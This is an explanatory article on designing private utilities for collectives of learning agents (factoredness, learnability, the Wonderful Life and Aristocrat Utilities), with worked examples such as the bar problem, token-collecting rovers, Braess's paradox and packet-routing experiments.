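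*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* warns that private utilities can add up to G without serving it. Any change that benefits every agent then raises G, but a selfish move may benefit only the agent who makes it. This is why selfish play in the ten-player bar moves away from the best split, even though the players' enjoyments add up to G. Factoredness requires only that a move change the mover's private utility and G in the same direction, whatever it does to the other agents' private utilities.

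In a factored collective, the Nash equilibria are exactly the joint moves at which no agent can raise G by changing only its own move. If the number of joint moves is finite, the one with the highest G is an equilibrium, so at least one equilibrium always exists without randomised play. Factoredness also helps away from equilibrium, where learning agents spend much of their time, because G rises whenever one agent increases its private utility while the others keep their moves fixed.

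That guarantee covers only one change at a time. When two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side, they still block each other, although either step alone would have cleared the way.

### Nearly factored utilities

A utility is either factored or not by this definition, but Wolpert suggests several ways to measure a "degree of factoredness". One is the probability that a random change in an agent's move shifts its private utility and G in the same direction, which is 1 for a factored utility.

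In the ten-player bar, if all 1,024 joint moves are equally likely, the degree of factoredness is about 4 per cent. There are 5,120 pairs of joint moves that differ in only one player's choice, and that player's enjoyment and G change in the same direction in only 200 of them. These 200 are the changes among the three most lopsided splits. In all the other pairs, the change that raises the player's own enjoyment lowers G.

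If we reverse the private utility, so that players enjoy crowds, the degree of factoredness jumps to 96 per cent, but players who start from an even split end up with the lowest possible G. The first player to switch joins a bigger crowd and is happier, and G rises from 0.821 to 0.840. Others follow, and G climbs to 0.881 and then to its maximum of 0.882. But the two players left on the quiet night also want to join the crowd. When they do, G drops to 0.707 and then to its minimum of 0.067, where it stays because nobody wants to leave.

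The 96 per cent is a correct average over random joint moves, but learning agents don't choose their moves at random. Here their private utility leads them to the few splits where it conflicts with G. Wolpert also mentions a local version of the measure, restricted to joint moves near a chosen one. It would be close to 1 around the even split and 0 when everyone chose the same night. A designer who relies on approximate factoredness therefore has to predict roughly where the agents will end up, which is part of what she hoped to avoid.

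### The team game and its noise

The simplest factored design is the *team game*, in which every agent's private utility is G. It needs no analysis, and difficulty arises only when the agents start to learn.

In one example, a hundred agents are split into fifty pairs. Each agent chooses left or right, and a pair adds 1 to G if its members match and subtracts 1 if they don't. One agent is trying to learn which choice is better. Its partner always chooses left, and the other 49 pairs choose at random.

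In a team game, the agent sees only the total, G. If it goes left instead of right, G rises by 2, but the other pairs contribute 49 random terms of +1 or −1. Each has a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 49 and a standard deviation of 7.

Suppose the agent tries each action n times and compares the two averages. The difference between them has a standard error of 7√(2/n). The true difference of 2 equals two standard errors when 2 = 2 × 7√(2/n), which gives n = 98. Even after 98 tries of each action, the worse action will have the higher average in about one of every 44 such comparisons.

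If the private utility is instead the score of the agent's own pair, +1 or −1, the agent needs to try each action only once. This utility is still factored because it leaves out only the noise from the other 49 pairs, whose contribution is the same whichever action the agent takes.

With m pairs, the team game needs 2(m − 1) trials per action, so 500 pairs would need 998. The pair score needs one trial per action, however large the collective.

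The calculation assumes that the other pairs behave at random. If each of them settled down enough to match 90 per cent of the time, the standard deviation would fall to 4.2 and the agent would need about 36 trials per action. Wolpert notes that agents are more likely to "freeze" into a static background if they seldom experiment. But such an agent also takes a long time to collect even 36 trials of the action it currently estimates to be worse. The noise is also greatest at the start, when the agents have the most to learn.

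Tumer and Wolpert accept that team games work well with few agents. With more agents, team games can still succeed, but slowly. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports that in the bar problem with 168 agents, the team game eventually reached the best attainable G. This took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, five times as long as with the Wonderful Life Utility, and 6,500 weeks when all seven nights counted equally, more than thirty times as long.

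A different task helps to separate the factors in the central equation. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had twenty agents each place one item in a bin. The goal was to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. The table shows the average number of bins in use after 200 steps.

| Method | Bins in use |
|---|---|
| Team game | 7.84 |
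| Team game with simulated annealing | 7.84 |
| Simulated annealing without learning | 6.00 |
| Wonderful Life Utility | 3.52 |
| Wonderful Life Utility with simulated annealing | 3.32 |

The team game did worse than annealing, a search method without any learning, though Wolpert and colleagues say they had tuned the annealing more carefully. Adding annealing to improve the search factor made no difference to the team game, and the small improvement it brought to the Wonderful Life Utility is within the margin of error of about 0.2 on each figure. Both private utilities are factored, so the large gap between them comes mainly from how well the agents could learn.

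### Learnability

*Learnability* reduces the comparison of an agent's own effect with everyone else's to a single number. The version in Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, compares two moves, a and b:

Λ = |E(U; a) − E(U; b)| / √(average of Var(U; x) over the agent's moves x).

E(U; a) is the expected utility of move a, given the kind of data the agent learns from, and Var(U; x) is the variance of the utility when the agent makes move x. The numerator is the signal, the difference the agent's choice makes to expected utility, and the denominator is the noise that remains when that choice stays the same.

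In the fifty-pairs example, the team game's learnability is 2/7, or about 0.29. If the partner always goes left, the pair score has no noise, so its learnability is infinite. If the partner goes left only 90 per cent of the time, the signal shrinks to 1.6 and the pair score has a standard deviation of 0.6, so its learnability is 2.67. The team game's learnability falls to 0.23.

Multiplying a utility by a positive constant leaves its learnability unchanged, because signal and noise grow by the same factor. Agents rewarded with 10G, for example, would find their effect on G no easier to see than agents rewarded with G. Scale can still matter to a particular learning algorithm. Many of the agents in these experiments choose moves with probabilities proportional to exp(estimated utility / T), where the temperature T controls how much they experiment. Choosing between two moves whose utilities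 differ by 2, such an agent picks the better one 88 per cent of the time at T = 1 but only 55 per cent at T = 10, even if it knows both utilities exactly.

For this reason, Wolpert's main result about learnability includes a condition on scale. If one utility has higher learnability than another for every pair of moves, then with suitable rescaling it also gives the agent a higher expected intelligence. The result depends on his premise that better information leads to better choices, and on the assumption that replacing one utility with the other shifts and stretches the distribution of values without changing its shape. Wolpert says the second assumption is often roughly true, but a designer would have to check it for their own system.

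Wolpert and Tumer describe learnability as how easily an agent can detect the effect, or "echo", of its own behaviour in a utility. They caution that it doesn't capture everything that affects an agent's performance. It also doesn't translate directly into learning speed. In the 168-agent bar problem, an earlier version of the measure put the Wonderful Life Utility's learnability at about eleven times that of the team game, but agents using it learned five times faster in one version of the task and more than thirty times faster in the other.

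Tumer and Wolpert use company pay to illustrate both properties. A chief executive who gives employees stock options makes their pay rise with the share price, so what is good for the company is good for them. Tumer and Wolpert say that stock options work better in small companies than in large ones. They attribute the difference to learnability, since an employee of a large company can hardly see how her work affects the share price.

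The illustration leaves out another explanation. If 10,000 employees share all the gains equally, an employee who adds $1,000 to the company's value receives ten cents. This would not matter for a program, because a hundredth of a cent per dollar ranks its moves in the same order as a whole dollar would. But a person also counts the effort, so her full private utility may rank staying idle above a move that raises G. Options in a large company would then not be factored, even if she could see the effect of her work clearly.

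### Opacity

In an earlier version of the theory, Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, used *opacity*, which is roughly the inverse of learnability. Take the actual joint move z and another possible one, z′. The opacity of U for agent i is the average, over the possible z′, of

|U(z) − U(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ)| / |U(z) − U(z′ᵢ, z₋ᵢ)|.

The numerator is the change in U when the others switch to their moves in z′ and the agent keeps its own. The denominator is the change when only the agent switches. Low opacity means the agent's own move changes U more than the others' moves do.

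They connect opacity to performance with an upper bound of 1 − K on an agent's expected intelligence, where K is at most the expected opacity. If the expected opacity is 0.1, for example, K is at most 0.1, so the bound is at least 0.9.

Low opacity thus ensures one necessary condition for high intelligence, but an agent with a poor learning algorithm may still remain far below the limit. High opacity doesn't prove that an agent will do badly, since K can be much smaller than the opacity.

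The fifty pairs show how loose the bound can be. If all hundred agents toss coins, the opacity is about 4 for the team game and 0.5 for the pair score. Yet the expected intelligence is 0.75 with either utility, because half the moves match the partner's and have an intelligence of 1, and the other half have an intelligence of 0.5. Wolpert and Tumer say that the bounds are usually tight in practice, but the proof does not establish this.

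### Why a utility can't usually be both factored and perfectly learnable

A perfectly learnable private utility would not depend on the other agents' moves at all, but in most collectives no factored utility can meet that condition. Wolpert's argument uses just two moves, a and b, and two contexts. Suppose the world utility G ranks a above b in one context and b above a in the other. A factored utility must rank the moves as G does in each context, so its values must change with the context.

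The fifty pairs are an example of this. Going left is better if the partner goes left and worse if the partner goes right, so the pair score has to depend on the partner's choice. The designer can remove the noise from the other 49 pairs but not the uncertainty about what the partner will do.

The conflict disappears if the ranking of an agent's moves from best to worst never depends on what the other agents do. For example, if G is the total weight of apples that a group of pickers collects from separate trees, each picker's own harvest is both factored and perfectly learnable, so there is little need for a theory of collectives in such a task.

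A designer can also choose perfect learnability and give up factoredness. In the fifty pairs, she could give every agent a utility of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The agents would learn this almost immediately, all the pairs would match, and G would reach its maximum of 50. But the degree of factoredness is only 50 per cent, because moving to the left raises G only if the partner is also on the left.

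So private utilities don't have to be factored for G to be high. But in this case the designer already knew a good joint move and was in effect ordering the agents to make it. If the task changed so that pairs scored for choosing different sides, the same reward would drive G to −50. A private utility calculated from the new G could still lead the agents to a good outcome without the designer having to work out which agent should go left.

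## How can such private utilities be constructed?

A designer can calculate a suitable private utility by starting with G and subtracting something from it. A *difference utility* has the form

gᵢ(z) = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ),

where D can be any function of the other agents' moves but must not depend on agent i's own move. If the agent switches from move b to move a and the others keep theirs, D cancels:

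gᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(b, z₋ᵢ) = G(a, z₋ᵢ) − G(b, z₋ᵢ).

When only the agent changes its move, its private utility and G change by the same amount, so every difference utility is factored. Setting D = 0 gives the team game. Any other D leaves the agent's preferences among its moves unchanged, so the designer can choose D purely to make learning easier.

### The Aristocrat Utility

Learnability is a ratio of signal to noise. D doesn't change the signal if the other agents behave the same way whichever move the agent makes. The best D therefore removes the most noise, meaning the variation in G that the other agents cause. It usually can't remove all the noise, because the others' effect on G may depend on the agent's move, while D has to be the same for every move.

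Give each of the agent's moves a a weight f(a), with the weights adding up to 1, and let M be the average of G over those moves in a given context:

M(z₋ᵢ) = Σₐ f(a) G(a, z₋ᵢ).

For any move, G(a, z₋ᵢ) equals M(z₋ᵢ) plus a deviation δ(a, z₋ᵢ), and in every context the deviations average to zero. The noise in the difference utility, averaged over the agent's moves, is then

Σₐ f(a) Var(G − D) = Var(M − D) + Σₐ f(a) Var(δ).

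The cross terms vanish because the deviations average to zero. The designer can't change the last term but can make Var(M − D) zero by setting D = M. The result is the *Aristocrat Utility*:

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − Σₐ f(a) G(a, z₋ᵢ).

The name loosely reflects how AU compares what the agent did with what it does on average. In the example of the fifty pairs, AU with equal weights is the pair score. The agent's two moves add +1 and −1 to the total from the other 49 pairs, so the average over its moves is that total, and subtracting it from the actual total leaves +1 or −1.

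Wolpert and Tumer arrived at AU by minimising expected opacity, and they describe the approximations this takes as "usually benign" without listing them. One set that works is easy to find. Opacity is an average of ratios, and D cancels from the denominator, where only the agent's own move changes. The numerator is

|G(z) − G(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ) − D(z₋ᵢ) + D(z′₋ᵢ)|.

Suppose we square this instead of taking its absolute value, treat the denominator as a constant, and draw the two contexts independently. The average of the square is then proportional to the noise in the earlier formula, so the same D minimises both.

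AU is the best choice only among utilities that subtract something from G itself. Wolpert notes that a designer may achieve higher learnability by first applying a non-linear increasing function to G.

### The self-consistency problem

Ideally, the weights f(a) are the probabilities with which the agent actually makes its moves. But those probabilities depend on how well the agent learns, which depends on its private utility. If a designer measures them under one private utility and uses them to calculate AU, the agent will behave differently once it is trained on AU, and the measurements will be out of date.

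A player in the ten-player bar might face four others on night A and five on night B. G is 0.821 if she goes to A and 0.840 if she goes to B. While she chooses at random, AU subtracts the average, 0.830, so she gets −0.0096 for A and +0.0096 for B. Once she picks B nine times out of ten, the average rises to 0.838, and the recalculated AU is −0.0173 for A and +0.0019 for B. Her reward for B has dropped by four fifths, although G for that choice is still 0.840. If she keeps running estimates, the one for B will soon fall too. The one for A, which she now rarely tries, may still be −0.0096, in which case the gap between her estimates shrinks from 0.019 to 0.0115.

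She still prefers B, because AU is factored for any fixed weights. Wrong weights only make it somewhat less learnable. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) avoids the problem by fixing the weights in advance, treating every action as equally likely.

### The Wonderful Life Utility

The *Wonderful Life Utility* does without probabilities by subtracting the value of G for a single imagined move, cᵢ:

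WLUᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ).

The designer chooses cᵢ, the *clamping parameter*, beforehand. *Clamping* an agent means replacing its move with cᵢ in the subtracted term, whatever the agent did. That term doesn't depend on the agent's actual move, so WLU is factored for every choice of cᵢ. WLU is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like without him.

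If cᵢ is one of the agent's own moves, WLU is AU with all the weight on that move. But cᵢ can also be a move the agent could never make. In the ten-player bar, we can write attending on night A as (1, 0) and on night B as (0, 1), so the sum of the players' moves gives the attendance on each night. Clamping a player to the null move (0, 0) removes her from the bar. Clamping her to (1, 1) puts her there on both nights, and clamping her to the average move (½, ½) counts her as half a person on each night.

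Tumer and Agogino warn that G must be defined for such "illegal" moves. The bar's formula works for half a person, but a designer may have to extend other world utilities to cover them. Wolpert sees this as an opportunity, since the designer can choose the values that make the utility easiest to learn.

The table gives the rewards of the player who faces four others on A and five on B. The last column gives the noise, the standard deviation of her reward for a given night when the other nine players choose by coin toss.

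| Private utility | Subtracted from G | She goes to A | She goes to B | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team game | 0 | 0.821 | 0.840 | 0.046 |
| WLU, null move | 0.952 | −0.131 | −0.112 | 0.050 |
| WLU, both nights at once | 0.709 | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| WLU, average move | 0.826 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| AU, even odds | 0.830 | −0.0096 | 0.0096 | 0.029 |

Going to B is better by 0.019 under all five. But her own enjoyment would be 0.082 on A and 0.050 on B, so a selfish player would choose A.

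With the null move, both of her rewards are negative because the total enjoyment would be higher if she weren't there. This WLU also equals her own enjoyment minus the enjoyment that the others who share her night lose because of her. On A, she enjoys 0.082 and reduces the enjoyment of each of the four others by 0.053, so her WLU is −0.131. Her private utility now includes the crowding that selfish players ignore. Economists call this internalising an externality, and it is closely related to the payments that Theodore Groves devised for people with preferences of their own.

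### From an even split to the best one

Suppose that all ten players use WLU with the null move and that one player at a time reconsiders her choice.

1. At 5 and 5, anyone who switches raises her WLU from −0.131 to −0.112, so somebody does.
2. At 4 and 6, a player on the quieter night can raise hers from −0.128 to −0.087 by joining the crowd. A player on the busier night would lose by leaving it.
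3. At 3 and 7, a player on the quieter night still gains by leaving, but only from −0.0664 to −0.0649.
4. At 2 and 8, each of the two on the quieter night has a WLU of 0.129 and would drop to −0.047 by switching. Each of the eight would go from −0.0649 to −0.0664. Nobody moves.

If everyone starts on the same night, the first two players to leave raise their WLU and a third would lower hers, so play again ends at 2 and 8. Any other difference utility would produce the same moves, since the gains are the same. The argument is weakest at the third step from an even split, where play moves from 3 and 7 to 2 and 8. The gain there is only 0.0015, far smaller than the noise in the table, so players who learn from experience may well hover between those two splits. The argument also assumes that players move one at a time. If all ten switched at once from an even split, the two groups would swap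 nights and the split would stay even.

### Choosing the clamp

Clamping to the average move approximates AU because the two calculations differ only in their order. AU computes G for each of the agent's moves and then averages the results, while this version of WLU averages the moves and then computes G. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to a mean-field approximation in physics, which replaces a fluctuating quantity with its average. The approximation is exact if, with the other agents' moves held fixed, the expected value of G equals G at the expected move, as it does whenever G is a linear function of the agent's own move.

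The fifty pairs meet the condition because a pair's score is the product of its members' moves, with left counted as +1 and right as −1, and so is linear in each move. In the ten-player bar, the enjoyment curve bends between whole numbers of people, so the two subtracted terms differ slightly, at 0.826 and 0.830. Wolpert and Tumer expect the approximation to work well whenever G is fairly smooth.

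As expected, AU has the least noise in the noise column, and the average move nearly matches it. A less expected result is that the null move has slightly more noise than the team game. With only two nights, a crowd on one leaves room on the other, so G doesn't vary much, and removing the player's effect on a single night gains little.

The null move does much better in a bigger bar. With 35 players, seven nights and the same enjoyment formula, its noise is about 0.07, while the team game's is roughly 0.2. The team game's reward includes the total enjoyment on the six nights a player doesn't attend, which cancels in WLU. Wolpert proves more generally that if most of the variation in G comes from a part the agent can't influence, WLU is far more learnable than G. In a spin glass, for example, clamping one atom leaves only the energy of its own interactions, however large the magnet.

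### What the designer has to know

Players in a team game need only the value of G, but sending it to them may take a lot of communication. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that a team game in a large network would require sending every router the throughput of the entire network at every step. WLU can require less communication. In a bar with seven nights, for example, a player's null-move WLU depends only on the attendance on her own night, which she can count herself.

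| Private utility | What a player in the seven-night bar needs | Values of G per round for 1,000 agents with 7 moves each |
|---|---|---|
| Team game | Total enjoyment over the week | 1 |
| WLU, null move | Attendance on her own night | 1,001 |
| WLU, every night at once | Attendance on the other six nights | 1,001 |
| WLU, average move | Attendance on all seven nights | 1,001 |
| AU | Attendance on all seven nights and the weights of her moves | 6,001 |

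The last column assumes that the designer works out G from scratch for every imagined joint move. WLU needs one imagined joint move for each agent, and AU needs one for each of the six moves the agent didn't make. When most of G cancels, as in the bar, the designer has much less to calculate.

A designer can also save computation by clamping several agents together. Wolpert proves that the utility remains factored even when the designer clamps more than the agent controls. A city could therefore give all the lights at one junction the same WLU, calculated by clamping the whole junction. If the thousand agents formed groups of ten, the designer would need to calculate G 101 times instead of 1,001. However, each light's reward would be noisier, because it would also reflect what the other nine did.

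### When G has no formula

All of these calculations require the value of G for a joint move that never happened. The designer can't get this value if they can measure G but have no formula for it, as with the throughput of a real network. One solution is to simulate the system, but that requires the detailed modelling that Wolpert and Tumer hoped to avoid.

Wolpert suggests estimating AU from past results instead. In his example, the players in a tournament meet in pairs, and each records its opponents, moves and payoffs. When player i meets player j again, i's average payoff in its earlier games against j approximates the average that AU subtracts. Each move is then weighted by how often i actually made it, so nobody has to specify the weights.

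The same method would work in the ten-player bar. Suppose our player has already faced four others on A and five on B ten times, choosing A three times and B seven times. Her average G was 0.834, so this time she would get about −0.013 for A and +0.006 for B. The gap is 0.019, as before, and she doesn't need to know the formula for enjoyment.

This works only if the same contexts recur. In the ten-player bar, only the number of others on each night matters, so there are ten contexts. In a network of a thousand routers with two links each, a router faces 2⁹⁹⁹ contexts and would have to group them by some summary, such as the lengths of nearby queues. A crude summary makes the estimate worse, but even a badly wrong estimate only adds noise. It doesn't distort the agent's incentives, because D can be any function of the other agents' moves.

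The exception is an error that depends on the agent's own move. If our player looked up her past averages by the total attendance on A, going there herself would change the total and so the entry she found. D would then depend on her choice, and the utility might no longer be factored. She has to look them up by the attendance of the others. Deep-learning versions of the method train a neural network to supply the estimate, and what they subtract must also not depend on the agent's own move.

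### Utilities over time

A rover's left turn at noon changes where it is all afternoon and may change what other rovers find. A designer who clamps that move has to decide how to treat everything that followed. Rerunning the day from noon for every rover would give an exact answer but may take far too much computation.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* avoids the rerun by clamping the move's whole *effect set*, which is every agent at each time the move affects it, and leaving the rest of the history as it was. The resulting history may be impossible, since nobody works out how events would have unfolded. But the subtracted term is the same whatever the agent did at noon, so the utility is factored.

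If the designer leaves out something that the move affects, this guarantee is lost. Including too much preserves the guarantee but makes the utility harder to learn. If the designer clamps everything, the subtracted term becomes a constant and the agents are back in a team game. Effect sets are therefore least useful for early moves that affect everything.

For some systems, the designer can get the same answer as a rerun with less computation. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, study systems in which each state depends only on the one before. If the dynamics are linear, the final state is a matrix C times the list of initial moves. To find the final state with agent i's initial move clamped to zero, the designer can therefore subtract the agent's actual initial move times column i of C from the actual final state.

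For example, suppose two agents make initial moves of 3 and 2, and the columns of C are (1, 0.2) and (0.5, 1). The final state is 3 × (1, 0.2) + 2 × (0.5, 1) = (4, 2.6). Subtracting the first agent's contribution gives (4, 2.6) − 3 × (1, 0.2) = (1, 2), the same state as a rerun without its move. The designer therefore doesn't have to rerun the system, but does have to know how each agent's move spreads through it. Wolpert and Lawson extend the method to quadratic dynamics and suggest a Taylor series, which approximates a curve by simpler terms, for other non-linear systems. *The Design of Collectives of Agents to Control Non-Markovian Systems* (Lawson and Wolpert, 2002) extends it to systems whose next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

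Wolpert and Lawson also simulated fifty agents that could observe only part of the system. These agents did better than fully informed agents in a team game. Their utilities were factored as long as the first term was the true G and only the subtracted term used partial observations. When both terms used partial observations, the utilities were no longer factored, but the agents did even better. A designer can therefore sometimes improve performance by using utilities that are less noisy but don't agree exactly with G.

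### Rewards within an episode

Tumer and Agogino apply WLU to agents that collect tokens of different values on a grid, a simplified model of rovers collecting rocks. G is the total value collected in an episode with a fixed number of steps. With the null move, an agent's WLU for the episode is the value of the tokens that nobody would have collected without that agent. To help the agents learn, Tumer and Agogino divide this into a reward for each step, equal to the change in WLU since the previous step.

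In a small example, two agents stand in a row of six squares and have two steps each. A token worth 10 lies two squares to the right of agent 1 and one square to the left of agent 2. Another token, worth 5, lies two squares to the right of agent 2. If each agent's private utility is the value of the tokens it collects, agent 2 takes the 10, agent 1 arrives too late, and neither collects the 5. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own moves, so this is an equilibrium with G = 10.

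Under WLU, agent 2 gets +10 for taking the large token on the first step and −10 on the second, when agent 1 would have reached it. Its total for the episode is zero, because agent 1 would have collected the token anyway, whereas going right would earn it 5. Agent 2 therefore goes right, agent 1 collects the 10, and G rises to 15. The agents need a learning algorithm that adds up rewards over an episode, since an agent that learned only from the first step's reward would still take the 10.

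AU is harder to calculate when an agent acts over many steps, because it averages over whole sequences of actions. An agent that can move in four directions for 20 steps has 4²⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. Tumer and Agogino instead average over the actions available at each step, treating them as equally likely, and do the same for WLU with an average clamp. This makes the calculation manageable, but the squares an agent can reach at each step depend on its earlier moves, so the subtracted term is no longer strictly independent of the agent's moves over the whole episode.

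### When AU and WLU should do badly

Under Wolpert's theory, these utilities should perform poorly in some conditions, which he considers relatively rare. Higher learnability reliably leads to better choices only if an agent's reward distribution has roughly the same shape under AU or WLU as under G. If the shape changes a lot, AU may do even worse than the team game.

The ten-player bar shows how the shape can change. When the other nine players choose their nights by coin toss, more than half of the variance in the team game comes from rounds in which all nine choose the player's own night, which has a probability of 1 in 512. With the null-move WLU, about three quarters of the variance comes from rounds in which she has at most one companion, which has a probability of 10 in 512. Learnability summarizes each pattern only by its variance, so we can't tell from the noise figures in the earlier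 table which players would learn faster.

Subtracting D leaves the average advantage of the better move the same but narrows the spread around it. The ambiguity curves for the old and new utilities can therefore cross, and then Wolpert's first premise doesn't determine which utility is better. He says that performance can fall substantially if the designer subtracts the clamped term without rescaling the result. For many of these agents, rescaling amounts to retuning their temperature.

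For some cases where AU fails, Wolpert proposes the *collapsed utility*. It applies when an agent's moves lead to at most two values of G in any given context. It gives 1 for the higher value and 0 for the lower, or 0 if there is only one value. The collapsed utility is factored, and the better move gets the same reward however small its advantage. In the ten-player bar, the step from 3 and 7 to 2 and 8 would earn 1 point instead of 0.0015.

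Wolpert argues that, if the agent's data leave no doubt about whether at least one of any two moves would earn 1 or 0, the collapsed utility with a low enough temperature should beat the team game at any temperature. This may require the other agents' moves to be nearly frozen. When they are not, ignoring the size of the gains is risky. An agent that can't tell which context it is in will choose the move that is most often better, even if that move occasionally loses far more than it usually gains.

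## Do designed private utilities work in experiments?

In simulations, agents trained on the Wonderful Life Utility (WLU) or the Aristocrat Utility (AU) usually reach a higher world utility, G, than agents in a team game, and the gap tends to widen as the collective grows. Wolpert, Tumer and their co-workers ran most of these simulations. It is harder to judge how much the designed utilities outperform other methods on the same tasks, because some of those methods were weak and some of the learners had help.

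### Bars and rovers

In the 168-player bar problem, players eventually did as well with the team game as with WLU, but they learned far more slowly. Wolpert and Tumer's 2001 paper, *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, used the bar problem again to compare the team game with WLU clamped to the null move, to every night at once and to the average move. Tumer and Agogino report that, in the earlier experiments, clamping to the average move almost always led to a better G than clamping to the null move.

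Their own test with token-collecting rovers is harder, because each rover has to learn a sequence of moves. They ran 40 rovers on a grid of 400 squares for episodes of 20 steps, and 100 rovers on 1,024 squares for episodes of 32 steps. The rovers had 1,000 episodes to learn. In the first layout, the most valuable tokens lay in one corner, with a smaller cluster near the centre, where the rovers started.

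Selfish rovers, rewarded only for the tokens they picked up themselves, all learned to head for the corner. Together they collected less than rovers that moved at random. Rovers in a team game did slightly better but learned slowly. Those rewarded with AU or the null-move WLU did very well, and 40 rovers with the average-move WLU came close to the maximum.

In theory AU should have performed best, but Tumer and Agogino note that their step-by-step averaging distorts AU more than WLU. The utility that is best in theory may therefore not be the best one a designer can calculate.

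To test how the utilities scale, the experiments increased the number of rovers from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of squares and the value of tokens per rover constant. The team game worked adequately with a few rovers, but its performance fell rapidly as more joined. Performance with WLU and AU hardly fell. This is the clearest support for the idea of learnability, because the team game is also factored and all the rovers faced the same task.

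The advantage of designed utilities over selfish play depends much more on the task. When Tumer and Agogino surrounded the best tokens with moderately valuable ones, selfish rovers did far better, because even when they crowded toward the same corner, they collected plenty of valuable tokens on the way. When the tokens were in random clusters separated by empty areas, selfish rovers did worse again.

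### When agents can't see one another

Calculating WLU usually requires knowing what the other agents did, which a rover behind a hill may be unable to observe. In *Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, Tumer tested four substitutes. Rovers and satellites motivated the work, but the test was a version of the bar problem in which 100 agents chose among resources, each with an ideal capacity of five users. Each agent could see only a certain share of the others.

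An agent can ignore the agents it can't see, or it can estimate their choices by scaling up the choices it can see. If it sees 40 per cent of the agents and four of them have chosen a resource, it assumes that ten have. It may or may not receive the true value of G by broadcast. The four utilities use different combinations of these options in the two terms of the difference.

| First term | Subtracted term | Factored? | Result |
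|---|---|---|---|
| True G | G for the visible agents only | Yes | Good with very little communication, then noisy |
| True G | G from the scaled-up estimate | Yes | Good with very little communication, then slow to learn |
| G for the visible agents only | The same, without the agent | No | Worst overall |
| G from the scaled-up estimate | The same, without the agent | Nearly | Best at most levels |

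The winning utility does not agree exactly with G, but any error in its estimate enters both terms and largely cancels. When the first term is the true G, the error enters only the subtracted term and becomes noise. This also explains why the utility in the first row did worse when agents could see half of the others than when they could see 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the subtracted term is so small that the agents are practically in a team game. At half, the term is large enough to matter but still too inaccurate to remove the noise.

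The utility that ignored unseen agents in both terms strayed too far from G. When agents could see 70 per cent of the others, G rose at first and then fell as training went on, because the agents became better at increasing a private utility that was poorly aligned with G.

Tumer compares four utilities and reports that the best came up to 75 per cent closer to the optimum than utilities using the same information. Only one of the other three used the same information, and it performed worst of the four. When communication was below about 10 per cent, the two utilities with a broadcast world utility, G, did better than the one reported as best.

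### Braess's paradox

Another set of experiments compares designed utilities with selfish routing. Braess's paradox is the standard example of how selfish routing can go wrong. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other.

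The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, 65 in total. The authorities then open a free, instantaneous link that lets drivers take both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first driver to try it needs about 40 minutes. Others follow, until all 4,000 take both narrow roads and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody goes back, because a route with a wide road would take 45 + 40 = 85.

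Suppose one of these drivers goes back. She loses five minutes, but each of the 3,999 others saves a hundredth of a minute on the road she left, which adds up to 40 minutes. WLU includes those 40 minutes, which a selfish driver's private utility leaves out.

With WLU, drivers would leave the narrow roads until one more car on either of them added as much total travel time as one more car on a wide road. This happens at 2,250 cars on each narrow road, when a driver spends 22.5 minutes there and delays the others by a total of 22.5 minutes. At that point 500 drivers use the link and 1,750 take each of the old routes. The average journey is 64.7 minutes, so the new link now shortens it by about 19 seconds. The benefit is unequal, since drivers who use the link need 45 minutes and the rest need 67.5.

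### Routing packets

Most data networks use some form of shortest-path routing, in which each router sends its packets along the path that is best for those packets, ignoring the effect on other traffic. In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank compared this method with WLU on two small simulated networks that each had a bottleneck. The goal was to minimise the total delay across all traffic.

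The shortest-path routers had access to the recent average load on every router, which real routers have to estimate. One group of WLU routers had the same data and calculated the best choice. Another group had to learn, so each router looked up the past occasion when its outgoing traffic was most similar and predicted the same reward. The table gives the average delay over 50 runs.

| Network and traffic | Shortest path, full knowledge | WLU, learned | WLU, full knowledge |
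|---|---|---|---|
| A, light | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| A, medium | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| A, heavy | 2.17 | 2.06 | 1.93 |
| B, light | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.92 |
| B, medium | 4.37 | 4.19 | 3.96 |
| B, heavy | 6.94 | 6.82 | 6.35 |

With equal knowledge, WLU cut the delay by 8.5 to 15 per cent. The learning routers cut it by 2 to 6 per cent. Wolpert and colleagues describe the learners as at least 36 per cent superior to any learning version of shortest-path routing. That figure is the average share of the gap between the first and last columns that the learners closed, not the reduction in delay.

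The learners also had more information than their description suggests. For each decision, a router chose at random between the path it had learned to prefer and the path that a fully informed shortest-path router would have taken. Wolpert and colleagues call this conservative, and it may have hurt the learners' performance. But many of their choices relied on full knowledge of the network, so we can't tell from the experiment how well they would have done without it.

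*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* extends the comparison to four kinds of network, with between five and eighteen routers, and measures the cost per packet before and after somebody adds new links. Counting the cases in its results where the new links made things worse gives the following:

| Network | Traffic and cost settings tried | Worse with shortest path | Worse with learned WLU |
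|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Hex | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Butterfly | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ray | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 18 | 5 |

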